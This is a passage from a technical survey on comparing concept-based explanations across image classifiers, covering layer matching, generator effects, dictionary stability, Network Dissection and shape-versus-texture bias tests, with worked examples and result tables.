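Dividing each effect by its ceiling puts the effects on a common scale, but the networks may still have different tasks. A network that only has to tell zebras from horses can rely on stripes alone, while one that must also recognise tigers needs more than stripes. The analyst can compare probabilities within the classes the networks share, but if they share none, there is no common output to measure.

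### Layers that do not correspond

Each TCAV score or discovered concept belongs to one layer, and two networks rarely have layers that match. Comparison should be easiest between networks with the same architecture, where "layer 3" at least refers to the same position. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) examined two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match pictures with their captions.

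A Visual Concept Connectome is a graph of a network's concepts at several layers. Its links show how much a concept at one layer contributes to a concept at the next layer chosen for study, or to the class itself. To score a link, Kowal and colleagues adapt TCAV. They nudge an image's activations towards the earlier concept and record whether the later activations move towards the centre of the later concept. The weight of the link is the share of images for which they do. These are the average weights of the links from each layer:

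| Layer | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.476 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 0.917 | 0.634 |

Concepts appear to have stronger effects in the CLIP network at layer 3 but weaker effects at layer 4, so an analyst's conclusion would depend on the layer chosen. This reversal may come partly from the fact that layer-3 links lead to concepts at layer 4, while layer-4 links lead to the class score, which the CLIP network computes by matching the image to a sentence naming the class. Differences in the kind of output also make scores hard to compare across networks, and they may exist even when the architectures are identical.

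With different architectures, the analyst also has to decide which layers to pair. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) compares three object detectors, networks that find objects in a picture and draw a box around each. SSD has about 20 convolutional layers and YOLOv5 has more than 50, so pairing the tenth layer of each would make little sense. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that similar concepts appear at a similar relative depth, and they suggest comparing layers spaced evenly through each network.

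Their own results don't follow the rule closely, though it is a sensible starting point. They number eleven layers in each network from 0 to 10 in order of depth. On photographs of faces, the layers with the best-matching concepts were layer 3 in YOLOv5, one between layers 5 and 6 in SSD, and layer 9 in Faster R-CNN. MobileNetV3, the CNN inside Faster R-CNN, also represented the same information in two separate regions, one near the beginning and one in the middle. When they chose less suitable layers, a concept could have several counterparts in the other network, or none.

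Nobody has a general method for choosing which layers to compare, and Kowal and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. TCAV scores can conflict across the layers of a single network, so a result from one pair of layers is weak evidence. An analyst can repeat the comparison at several pairs and report whether the same network scores higher each time.

### Two sets of images, two effects

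CaCE measures an effect on the output, so it does not require choosing a layer. But its value depends on the process that generates the images, which Goyal and colleagues mark with a subscript $g$ in their definition.

Suppose that in two identical networks, adding a car right next to a bicycle raises the "bicycle" score by 0.4, and adding one in the distance raises it by 0.1. One analyst uses a generator trained on city streets, which puts the car next to the bicycle 80% of the time and in the distance otherwise. Another uses a generator trained on country roads, which puts it next to the bicycle only 20% of the time. The first analyst gets an effect of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the second gets 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16. Both results are correct, but they measure different quantities under the same name, "the effect of cars", because each averages over a different mix of car positions.

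In practice this situation would be common, because the standard recipe trains the autoencoder on the classifier's own training data. Two classifiers with different training sets then get two different generators. The pasted-object experiments give an idea of how much can go wrong:

| Bathrooms / showers with the object | True effect | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |
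| 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 |

The network in the second row depended on the object almost twice as much as the network in the third. According to the encoder-decoder estimates, it depended on it slightly less. The decoder-only estimates put all three networks in the right order here, but not always elsewhere. On the celebrity faces, they gave 0.537 to the network trained with 98% blonde women and 2% blonde men, and 0.479 to the one trained with 95% and 5%. The reference effects were 0.448 and 0.468. (This second reversal is weaker evidence, since the reference values are close together and came from a generator themselves.)

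The remedy is to give both networks the same edited images. If a program made the edit exactly, as with the coloured bars, the two effects then come from the same change. If a learned generator made the edit, the images contain the same errors for both networks, but those errors don't necessarily cancel in the comparison. For example, if the editor slightly blurs every picture, a network trained on blurred photographs may ignore the blur while the other loses confidence. Running a no-op control on both networks would show whether this is happening.

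The choice of images also affects methods that don't edit them. A concept vector depends on the whole probe dataset, including the images that don't show the concept. Kim and colleagues often used relative vectors, which separate stripes, for example, from dots and meshes instead of random photographs. Such a vector represents what distinguishes stripes from other textures, while an ordinary one may partly represent the presence of any texture. Comparing a score of 0.9 from one with a score of 0.7 from the other would therefore reveal little about the two networks. Analysts can easily avoid this problem by using the same positive and negative images for both networks.

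### One network's wheel, another's tyre and hub

Discovered concepts raise a harder problem, because the networks don't share a list of them. Suppose a discovery method finds "wheel" in network A with an importance of 0.40, and "tyre" and "hub" in network B with 0.25 and 0.20. Comparing the highest score from each network suggests that A relies more on wheels, but adding B's two scores gives 0.45, which suggests that B does.

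Whether the analyst can add the scores for the tyre and the hub depends on the type of score. Contributions to a last-layer logit add up, but removal scores may not, as with the police van's wheels and logo. TCAV scores can't be added, since 0.8 and 0.7 would make 1.5 on a scale that ends at 1. The safe procedure is to remove the tyre and the hub together and measure the effect, but this requires knowing that B's version of a wheel consists of only these two concepts.

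The split into tyre and hub may not even reflect a difference between the networks. Factorisations are not unique, and the ambiguity goes beyond the arbitrary units of NMF. Take a layer with two channels and two image regions:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

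Both factorisations are exact and contain no negative numbers. In the first, the two concepts are the channels, and each region contains some of both. In the second, each region contains one unit of a single concept. If the class weights are 3 and 1, the first region adds 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 to the logit. The first dictionary divides this into contributions of 6 and 1, and the second into 7 and 0. Both explanations are correct, so if one analyst used the first dictionary for network A and another used the second for an identical network B, they would report a difference that doesn't exist.

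Real data and restrictions such as sparsity narrow the choice. One can test how much by running the same method on the same network more than once.

### How much a rerun changes

Fel and colleagues did this for SAEs and related methods in *Archetypal SAE*. They trained each dictionary four times on the same activations and changed only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ with $n$ directions each, they pair the directions so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible:

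$$\mathrm{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(D_i,\,D'_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing them. If a dictionary has three concepts, and their best partners have similarities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the stability is 0.7.

The detailed results are for DINOv2, a vision transformer, with 2,000 concepts. The last column gives the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary can reconstruct.

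| Method | Stability | Variation rebuilt |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAE that keeps the $k$ largest values (TopK) | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| SAE with learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

An average stability of about 0.5 could mean that half the concepts survive a rerun and the other half are new, as Fel and colleagues suggest, or that every concept has a match pointing about 57 degrees away from it. This stability is much better than chance, since two random dictionaries of this size would score only about 0.1, but much worse than an analyst would want. In their example for the class "rabbit", the second most important concept in one run had no real counterpart in the next, where its closest match had a similarity of 0.58.

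The difference between the explanations of networks A and B has to be larger than the difference between two runs on A before it is evidence that the networks differ. If two runs on one network disagree about its second most important concept, then finding different second concepts in A and B isn't such evidence. Few analysts could check this from published explanations, which tend to come from a single run. The similarity of the concept dictionaries also doesn't measure how much the importance scores vary between runs, so an analyst would have to recompute the scores for every run.

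The two NMF variants are far more stable but rebuild the activations less accurately. The archetypal SAE is an attempt to get both. An ordinary SAE may place its directions anywhere, including where no activations ever occur. In an archetypal SAE, every direction has to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The relaxed version allows a small deviation $\Lambda$:

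$$D=WC+\Lambda .$$

Fel and colleagues use k-means to find the 32,000 typical activations in $C$. Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one concept. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but keeps $C$ fixed.

The improvement from 0.54 to 0.93 with no real loss of accuracy is impressive, but it may be partly due to the starting point. In the published pseudocode, each concept starts as one of the k-means centres. If all four runs used the same centres in the same order, they started with the same dictionary, and some agreement at the end would be unsurprising. Repeating the k-means step for each run would be a stricter test.

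Other evidence, some of it from a CNN, suggests that the concepts are better as well as more stable. On ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues checked whether the dictionary contained directions close to the network's class weights. With the largest dictionary, the average similarity was 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.31 for the ordinary TopK SAE. They also made collages of four known objects, such as different gems, and tested whether each object had a concept whose activation indicated its presence. Accuracy was 96% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 82% for the TopK version.

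A stable method reduces noise, but it doesn't give two networks a common list of concepts. The similarity between two directions is meaningful only within one activation space. Channel 17 of one CNN doesn't correspond to channel 17 of another, even if the networks differ only in their random starting weights. Matching their concepts therefore requires another basis for comparison, such as how the concepts respond to the same images.

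### Named concepts vary too

Choosing the concepts by hand gives both networks the same list of names, which removes the wheel-and-tyre problem but not the noise. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) trained concept vectors in several CNNs, with 50 random seeds for each concept. They then measured recall, here the share of relevant photographs (such as pictures of cats for the concept "tail") that a vector retrieves. They also tried a modified method that averages several classifiers and changes the inputs slightly to push the concept examples and the random examples apart.

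| Concept | Network | Ordinary vectors: mean (range) | Modified vectors: mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tail | VGG16 | 52% (18–86%) | 81% |
| Tail | ResNet18 | 67% (3–85%) | 77% |
| Fins | VGG16 | 18% (1–41%) | 77% |
| Fins | ResNet18 | 44% (3–77%) | 62% |

With ordinary vectors, "tail" had a higher average recall in ResNet18 than in VGG16. But the standard deviations were 15 and 21 percentage points, so if the results are roughly normally distributed, VGG16 would score higher about a quarter of the time in a comparison of single runs on each network. Averaging over more runs solves this, and the averages over 50 seeds are clearly different.

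The table also shows a problem that more runs don't solve. With the modified vectors, VGG16 has the higher recall for both concepts, and for "fins" the order changes by a wide margin. So the ranking of the two networks depended on how Soni and colleagues built the vectors. Recall measures how well a vector detects a concept, not how much the concept matters to a prediction. But TCAV scores use the same vectors, so they are likely to depend on how the vectors are built too.

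An analyst can measure the stability of the vectors before comparing anything. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) do this by multiplying two averages: the $F_1$ score with which the vectors tell the concept from other concepts, and the cosine similarity between vectors for the same concept from different runs. Vectors with an $F_1$ score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.5 would get 0.45, because the concept is easy to detect but its direction varies between runs. Across six CNNs, Mikriukov and colleagues found that averaging the activations over all positions before training can make the vectors more stable. This averaging also discards information about where the concept is in the picture.

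### Concepts of different sizes

Giving the discovery method the same image pieces for both networks also makes their dictionaries more alike. ACE does this as a side effect, because it divides images by colour before passing them to a network.

Kowal and colleagues instead divide each picture according to the layer's own activations. They start at the deepest layer and split each region further at the layers before it. The average size of a concept, as a percentage of the image, then depends on both the network and the layer:

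| Layer | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-b (transformer) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 6.8 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 23.9 | 15.5 | 35.8 |
| 4 | 47.9 | 46.8 | 54.1 |

ACE's concepts covered between 1.0% and 2.8% of the image in every network and layer, a spread of less than 2 percentage points. With the connectome, the spread reached over 40 points between layers and about 20 between networks. The 20-point difference was between a CNN and a transformer. The two CNNs differed by at most 8 points, and by only 1 at the last layer.

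A concept's size affects its importance. Removing a concept that covers a quarter of the picture is likely to change the prediction more than removing one that covers a seventh, whatever the concepts show. ACE's uniform pieces make the comparison fairer in this respect, but their similar size comes from the segmentation, not from the networks. If VGG16 represents smaller parts than ResNet-50 at some depth, equal pieces would hide that difference. Kowal and colleagues argue that different architectures are unlikely to capture concepts of the same size at every layer, which seems right. A method that gives both networks the same concepts therefore tends to follow each network less closely, and vice versa.

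The connectome also depends on arbitrary choices. A standard rule picks the number of segments, and Kowal and colleagues note that another rule could produce a different graph. They say the segments were consistently meaningful in practice, so they don't consider this a serious limitation. That may be enough for explaining one network, but comparing two requires checking whether the differences between their graphs remain under another rule.

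### Explanations with unequal errors

Many explanations describe a surrogate model rather than the network itself. In their review of earlier work, Mikriukov and colleagues reject surrogates such as decision trees, rule sets and graphs of concepts for comparing CNNs quantitatively, because they don't reproduce the original network closely enough. They make this point in a single sentence and offer no experiment to support it, but it is easy to see how the problem arises.

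Suppose that removing stripes lowers the surrogate's "zebra" probability by 0.30 for network A and by 0.20 for network B. If both surrogates may be wrong about such changes by up to 0.15, the true effects could be 0.20 in A and 0.30 in B. One surrogate may also be less accurate than the other. In Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark, the same SAE method put about 20% of the probability on the wrong classes for a ResNet-50 and 57% for a VGG11. Comparing these two explanations would mean comparing a fairly good description of one network with a poor description of the other.

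I don't think it follows that surrogates are useless here.

The objection would not apply if the surrogates reproduced both networks almost exactly, and a weighted sum of concepts can come close to this at the last layer of many CNNs. In practice, the two scores can be compared if the gap between them is clearly larger than the errors of the two surrogates, measured on images in which the concept changes.

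### Many scores and one verdict

Someone who has to choose between two networks usually wants a single answer, for instance which of them relies more on the background. Suppose the analyst has solved all the problems so far and has comparable scores for three background concepts:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grass | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Snow | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Largest score | 0.30 | 0.15 |
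| Sum | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Number of scores above 0.10 | 1 | 3 |

A relies more on the background if we compare the largest scores, but B relies on it slightly more if we compare the sums and much more if we compare the counts. If some scores are negative, we must also choose whether to sum the scores themselves or their absolute values, since +0.3 and −0.3 sum to zero but their absolute values sum to 0.6.

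Averaging effects over classes causes the same problem. If the background has an effect of 0.6 on 10 of network A's 100 classes and none on the rest, the average is 0.06. If it has an effect of 0.1 on all 100 classes in network B, the average is 0.10. B has the higher average, but A would be the worse choice for someone who mainly photographs those ten classes.

Using Shapley values doesn't make concept scores comparable across networks. Their sum over the full set of concepts is fixed by the total they divide, so it can't show which network relies more on any particular part of that set. The analyst still has to choose which concepts count as background.

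Kowal and colleagues describe each layer of a network by its number of concepts, the number of links per concept, and the average and variance of the link weights, rather than reducing the network to one number. In their most detailed graphs, the number of concepts peaks at around 20, about 30–40% of the way through the network, and falls to about two at the end. Averages from these layers are hard to compare directly, because one covers around 20 concepts and the other about two.

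They also compare a ResNet-50 with a transformer, MViT, for the class "tow truck". Over half of the CNN's concepts showed mainly background, while the transformer had only one such concept. The CNN might rely more on the background, or the clustering might have divided its background into more pieces, and we can't tell which from the number of concepts.

No rule for combining scores is right for every purpose, and better measurements won't produce one. An analyst can avoid the problem by choosing the question first and measuring the answer directly. For example, an analyst who wants to know how much accuracy each network would lose on unfamiliar backgrounds can replace all the backgrounds at once and measure the loss.

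### The case for comparing effects on the output

That experiment suggests a reasonable objection to these doubts about comparison. Two networks may have nothing in common internally, but both accept the same photographs and can produce probabilities for the same classes. If an analyst shows both the same images, makes the same change and measures the result in the same unit, the analyst can compare the effects without choosing a layer or matching dictionaries.

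Suppose an analyst has four zebra photographs and a version of each without stripes. Removing the stripes lowers the "zebra" probability by 0.40, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.45 in network A, and by 0.30, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.25 in network B. The drops are larger in A by 0.10, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20, or 0.125 on average. Each difference compares the networks on the same pair of pictures, so it doesn't matter that some zebras are easier to recognise than others. With a few hundred photographs, the analyst could also estimate how certain the average difference is.

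Goyal and colleagues made this kind of comparison by repeating the coloured-digit experiment with three classifiers: a ResNet-100, a ResNet-1 and a small CNN with two convolutional layers. All three had the same ten classes and were tested with the same switch of colour. The more complex classifier tended to be more affected by the link between colour and digit, and had higher CaCE values than the simpler ones. Goyal and colleagues don't give the figures for the simpler classifiers, so the size of the difference is unknown, but the comparison seems sound.

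The objection is valid for the problems of layer and dictionary, and using the same images for both networks removes the generator problem to the extent that the edits are accurate. The scores still depend on whether effects are measured in probability or log-odds. They also depend on which photographs are chosen, so a result for zebras on the savannah may not hold for zebras in a zoo.

The result also shows only the effect on the output. If removing stripes changes neither network's output, one network may be unable to detect stripes while the other detects them but does not use them in its prediction. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to look inside both networks, which brings back the problems of matching layers and concepts.

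## Comparing networks on a fixed set of concepts

The simplest way to compare networks is to choose the concepts in advance and test every network on them, using the same images and output scale. The procedure has five steps.

1. List the concepts and fix a definition of each, either as a set of labelled images or as an exact edit.
2. Edit the test images once, and give the same originals and edited versions to every network.
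3. Choose one unit for the output, such as the probability of the right class or the share of images classified correctly, over classes that all the networks have.
4. Record how much each network's output changes for each concept, and compare the networks image by image.
5. If the claim is about an architecture, train several networks of each kind from different random seeds, and check that the kinds differ by more than the seeds do.

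To interpret the result, readers need to know the concepts, the strength of each edit, the classes and the output unit. They also need each network's accuracy on the unedited images, because a network that was often wrong before the edits has less accuracy to lose.

### One colour change, three classifiers

Goyal and colleagues compared three networks that classify digits, and colour tended to have a larger effect on ResNet-100 than on the two simpler networks. The effect on ResNet-100 fell from 0.094 to 0.058 as colour predicted the digit less reliably in the training images. Without figures for the other two networks, we can't tell whether architecture matters as much as this change in the training images.

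The larger effects may also partly reflect greater confidence. Suppose a new colour makes two networks switch from one digit to another on every image. Network A gives its chosen digit a probability of 0.99, network B gives its chosen digit 0.60, and both divide the rest equally among the other nine digits. The average absolute change in probability over the ten classes is then 0.198 for A but 0.111 for B, although the new colour changes every prediction in both. Reporting how often the predicted digit changes would help separate confidence from reliance on colour.

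The experiment also tests only one concept, colour. A small CNN that mostly ignores colour might depend on stroke thickness instead, and recolouring the digits would not reveal this.

### Counting the concepts in a layer

Researchers can also use a fixed list to compare what networks represent internally. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted how many concepts from such a list had a matching channel in each network. Their list comes from Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes.

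For each channel, or unit, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above that level. The score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is the intersection over union of the marked and labelled pixels:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

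$M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels that the unit marks in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labeled $c$. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, 3,000 pixels are labeled "dog", and 400 are in both sets, the score is 400/3,600 = 0.11.

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient. In the same example, an overlap of 155 pixels would be enough, even though the other 845 of the unit's 1,000 marked pixels would not show a dog. Zhou and colleagues report that other thresholds change the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

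The 0.5% cut-off makes it hard for widespread concepts to qualify. A colour that covers 20% of all pixels can score at most about 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, however well a unit detects it. Zhou and colleagues chose the tight cut-off to bring out specific concepts, and with a looser one they assigned more units to colours and textures.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so ten units that detect dogs count as one. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the highest count, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But VGG came first when Zhou and colleagues divided the count by the number of units. They preferred the plain count because it better measures the variety of concepts, though they acknowledged that it might favour large networks.

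One of their experiments supports this concern. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the number of units in its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768. Many more concepts then had a detector, although accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, made no significant difference. However, the count is fairly reproducible, since three AlexNets with different random starting weights had similar results.

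### What the count says about predictions

The count does not directly measure which concepts a network uses for its predictions. To test whether single units were special, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network's output for every image stays the same. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have counts that differ by a factor of five.

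The detectors' names are also uncertain. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, 71% of human votes accepted the automatic names, compared with 91% for names written by people. Using Broden for every network at least avoids the problem Ramaswamy and colleagues found, where the same channel received different names depending on the image collection used.

A breakdown by type of concept can be more useful than the total because it can reveal gaps that the total does not. For example, Zhou and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to colour grey photographs, presumably because its input contained no colour.

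### TCAV on GoogLeNet and Inception V3

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, and reported results on both for zebras, cucumbers, golf balls and suits. The concepts included striped, dotted and zigzagged textures for zebras, and three kinds of tie for suits.

They concluded that some results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras, and that others showed signs of bias. For example, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had gender among its class labels.

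They did not conclude that one network relied more on stripes than the other, and their experiment wasn't designed to settle this. They tested all layers of GoogLeNet but only the last three of Inception V3, and the scores depend only on the signs of the derivatives, not their sizes.

An analyst can still make a more limited comparison by checking whether "striped" scores higher than "dotted" and "zigzagged" in both networks. This compares concepts only within each network, so the two scales don't have to match. But the same order in both networks would not show that they depend on stripes equally.

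### Shape bias as a single number

Many comparisons of image networks use only two concepts, shape and texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2018. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the texture of another, to make images with conflicting cues, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. A network's shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}},$$

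where $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images for which it chooses the class of the shape, and $n_{\text{texture}}$ is the number for which it chooses the class of the texture. With 30 shape answers and 70 texture answers, the shape bias is 30%. Geirhos and colleagues found that CNNs trained on ImageNet often followed the texture, whereas people usually followed the shape.

*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) reports the shape bias of 624 networks, including CNNs and vision transformers. It ranged from about 10% to just over 60%, compared with about 95% for people. More accurate networks tended to have a higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.45). This relationship was strong for ResNeXt, a family of CNNs, but not significant for ViT, a family of transformers.

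Expressing shape bias as a single percentage makes it easy to rank hundreds of networks, but it can be misleading. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise when a network gets no better at recognising shapes. If shape accuracy stays at 20% while texture accuracy falls from 20% to 10%, shape bias increases from 50% to 67%.

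Shape bias also depends on which labels the test allows. The test normally considers only a small set of classes, even if the network's first choice is outside that set. With all of ImageNet's labels available, CNNs in the 2026 study correctly identified the shape in 4% of images on average and the texture in 21%. With the restricted set, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape bias would be 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted set, although the networks and images are the same.

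Kim, Lee and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, which tests shape and texture on separate images and reports a score for each. Each score is the mean reciprocal rank of the correct class among all the labels. If the correct class comes first, second and fourth for three images, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 0.58. This design avoids the problems of the ratio and the restricted labels. But the shape images and texture images come from different classes, so comparing two networks on the same score is safer than comparing a network's shape score with its texture score.

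### Removing one feature at a time

Another approach is to weaken a feature in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy a network loses. *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides the accuracy on altered images by the accuracy on the originals. A ratio of 0.8 means the network kept 80% of its accuracy, and a lower ratio means the feature mattered more.

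Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used the same ratio to challenge the conclusion that Geirhos and colleagues had reached. They had three objections to the conflict images and the way people were tested on them:

- The supposed texture also contained colour and pieces of shape.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage in networks that combine evidence from all positions.
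- The human participants chose their answers by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to follow shape.

Their own test used 800 photographs from 16 classes. They cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, then did the same with a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows the share of accuracy that people and five of the CNNs kept.

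| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.437 | 0.815 | 0.891 |

Shuffling the small pieces did the most damage to every network. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two ResNet50s share an architecture, so the large difference between them (0.276 and 0.618) must come from training.

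It is less clear that the better-trained ResNet50 relies less on local shape. Its training included images with missing or replaced patches, which may have made it less sensitive to shuffled patches. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and testing could affect their results.

Shuffling also creates edges between the pieces, which can affect accuracy. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues drew the boundaries of a shuffled 8 × 8 grid over the original photographs without moving any pieces. The ResNet50 with basic training kept only 54% of its accuracy, while ConvNeXtV2 kept 91%. The lines interrupt some shapes, so this doesn't measure the artefact alone, but it shows how differently two networks can react to the same side effect of an edit. Full shuffling reduced these figures to 7% and 35%, so the lines alone don't explain the main result.

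### Why the two tests can rank networks differently

The conflict test measures whether a network classifies an image by shape or by texture when the two point to different classes. The suppression test measures how accurately it classifies images when one cue is weaker. A network can classify by texture when the cues conflict and still recognise the object without texture.

Suppose that shape and texture each add evidence for a class, and that a network recognises an object confidently when the total reaches a threshold. In network A, shape adds 3, texture adds 4, and the threshold is 2. In network B, shape adds 3, texture adds 2, and the threshold is 4. On an image with the shape of one class and the texture of another, A predicts the texture class and B predicts the shape class, so A appears to rely on texture more than B does. Removing the texture from an ordinary photograph leaves a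 total of 3 in both networks. This is enough for A but not for B, so B now appears to rely on texture more than A does.

Each ranking is correct for what its test measures. The conflict test is more relevant when cues may conflict, as with a car in a zebra-print wrap, and suppression is more relevant when a cue may be missing, as in a blurred photograph. The low texture reliance that Burgert and colleagues report is therefore compatible with the original finding that CNNs often classify by texture when cues conflict.

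### A reply about unequal damage

Claiming that a CNN relies more on shape than on texture requires comparing two different edits, and one may destroy more information than the other. Burgert and colleagues found that a texture filter with almost the same settings preserved about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid preserved all of the texture but only 18% of the shape.

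Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to match the damage. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and measure how well these separate the 16 classes. If $J$ is the spread between classes divided by the spread within them, their Semantic Degradation Index is

$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

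If an edit lowers $J$ from 2.0 to 1.5, the SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, then compared the edits at similar SDI values. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. This supports the view that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the 2025 conclusion.

The objection to unmatched edits is sound, but matching them may not be the only cause of the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which leaves neighbouring parts of an object connected, and used Gaussian blur, which removes more of the edges than the filter in the main 2025 experiment. Equal damage to hand-designed features may not mean equal damage to the information a CNN could use. The index may also exaggerate some losses, because Jiang and colleagues fitted the space for separating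 the classes to the same 800 clean images that provide $J_{\text{clean}}$.

This leaves open whether CNNs generally rely more on shape or on texture. The problem affects comparisons between two networks less, because both can receive the same edit at the same strength. An analyst can say that one ResNet50 loses more accuracy than the other when the pieces are shuffled, without deciding how much blur is equivalent to that shuffling. Jiang and colleagues compared CNNs with vision transformers in this way and found that the transformers generally kept more accuracy under both edits.

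### What the list and the total leave out

In the 2025 table, the four ratios average 0.75 for EfficientNet and 0.77 for ConvMixer, so the two networks look almost equally robust on average. But EfficientNet keeps 24% of its accuracy when local shape is disrupted, compared with 44% for ConvMixer, while ConvMixer loses more accuracy than EfficientNet without texture or colour. EfficientNet is therefore probably the better choice for greyscale photographs, other things being equal.

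Burgert and colleagues also found that a ResNet50 relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of ImageNet's classes. Zebras were among the classes for which it relied unusually little on local shape, so the overall result is a poor guide to how the network recognises zebras.

How much a network relies on texture also depends on the other classes in the task. Dai and colleagues trained some networks to distinguish pigs from cats, dogs and lions, and others to distinguish them from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions. Weakening the pigs' texture reduced accuracy more in the second task, where hair set the pigs apart from the other animals. A ranking of networks by texture reliance should therefore list the classes it covers.

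Finally, like any test of hand-picked concepts, the comparison misses whatever isn't on the list. Two networks could have identical results for shape, texture and colour even if only one recognises zebras partly by the savannah. Broden has the same limitation despite its 1,197 concepts. Zhou and colleagues mention "the corner of a room" as something a unit might detect but Broden doesn't label.

Removing all the listed concepts at once partly checks whether a network uses anything else. If it still classifies many images correctly, either it is using something else or the edits have left some of the listed concepts behind. If its accuracy collapses, the test is inconclusive, because the combined edits may have destroyed the rest of the picture too.

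## Comparing networks by matching the concepts they learned

Discovery methods can find concepts missing from a fixed list, such as the savannah behind zebras in a photo, but they produce a separate concept dictionary for each network. The analyst then has to work out whether concept 3 in one dictionary corresponds to concept 7 in another, or has no match.

Directions from two networks' activation spaces can't be compared directly, so most matching methods compare how concepts activate on the same images. Some extract a concept dictionary from each network and match the concepts afterwards, while others train one dictionary on several networks at once.

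### Overlapping masks

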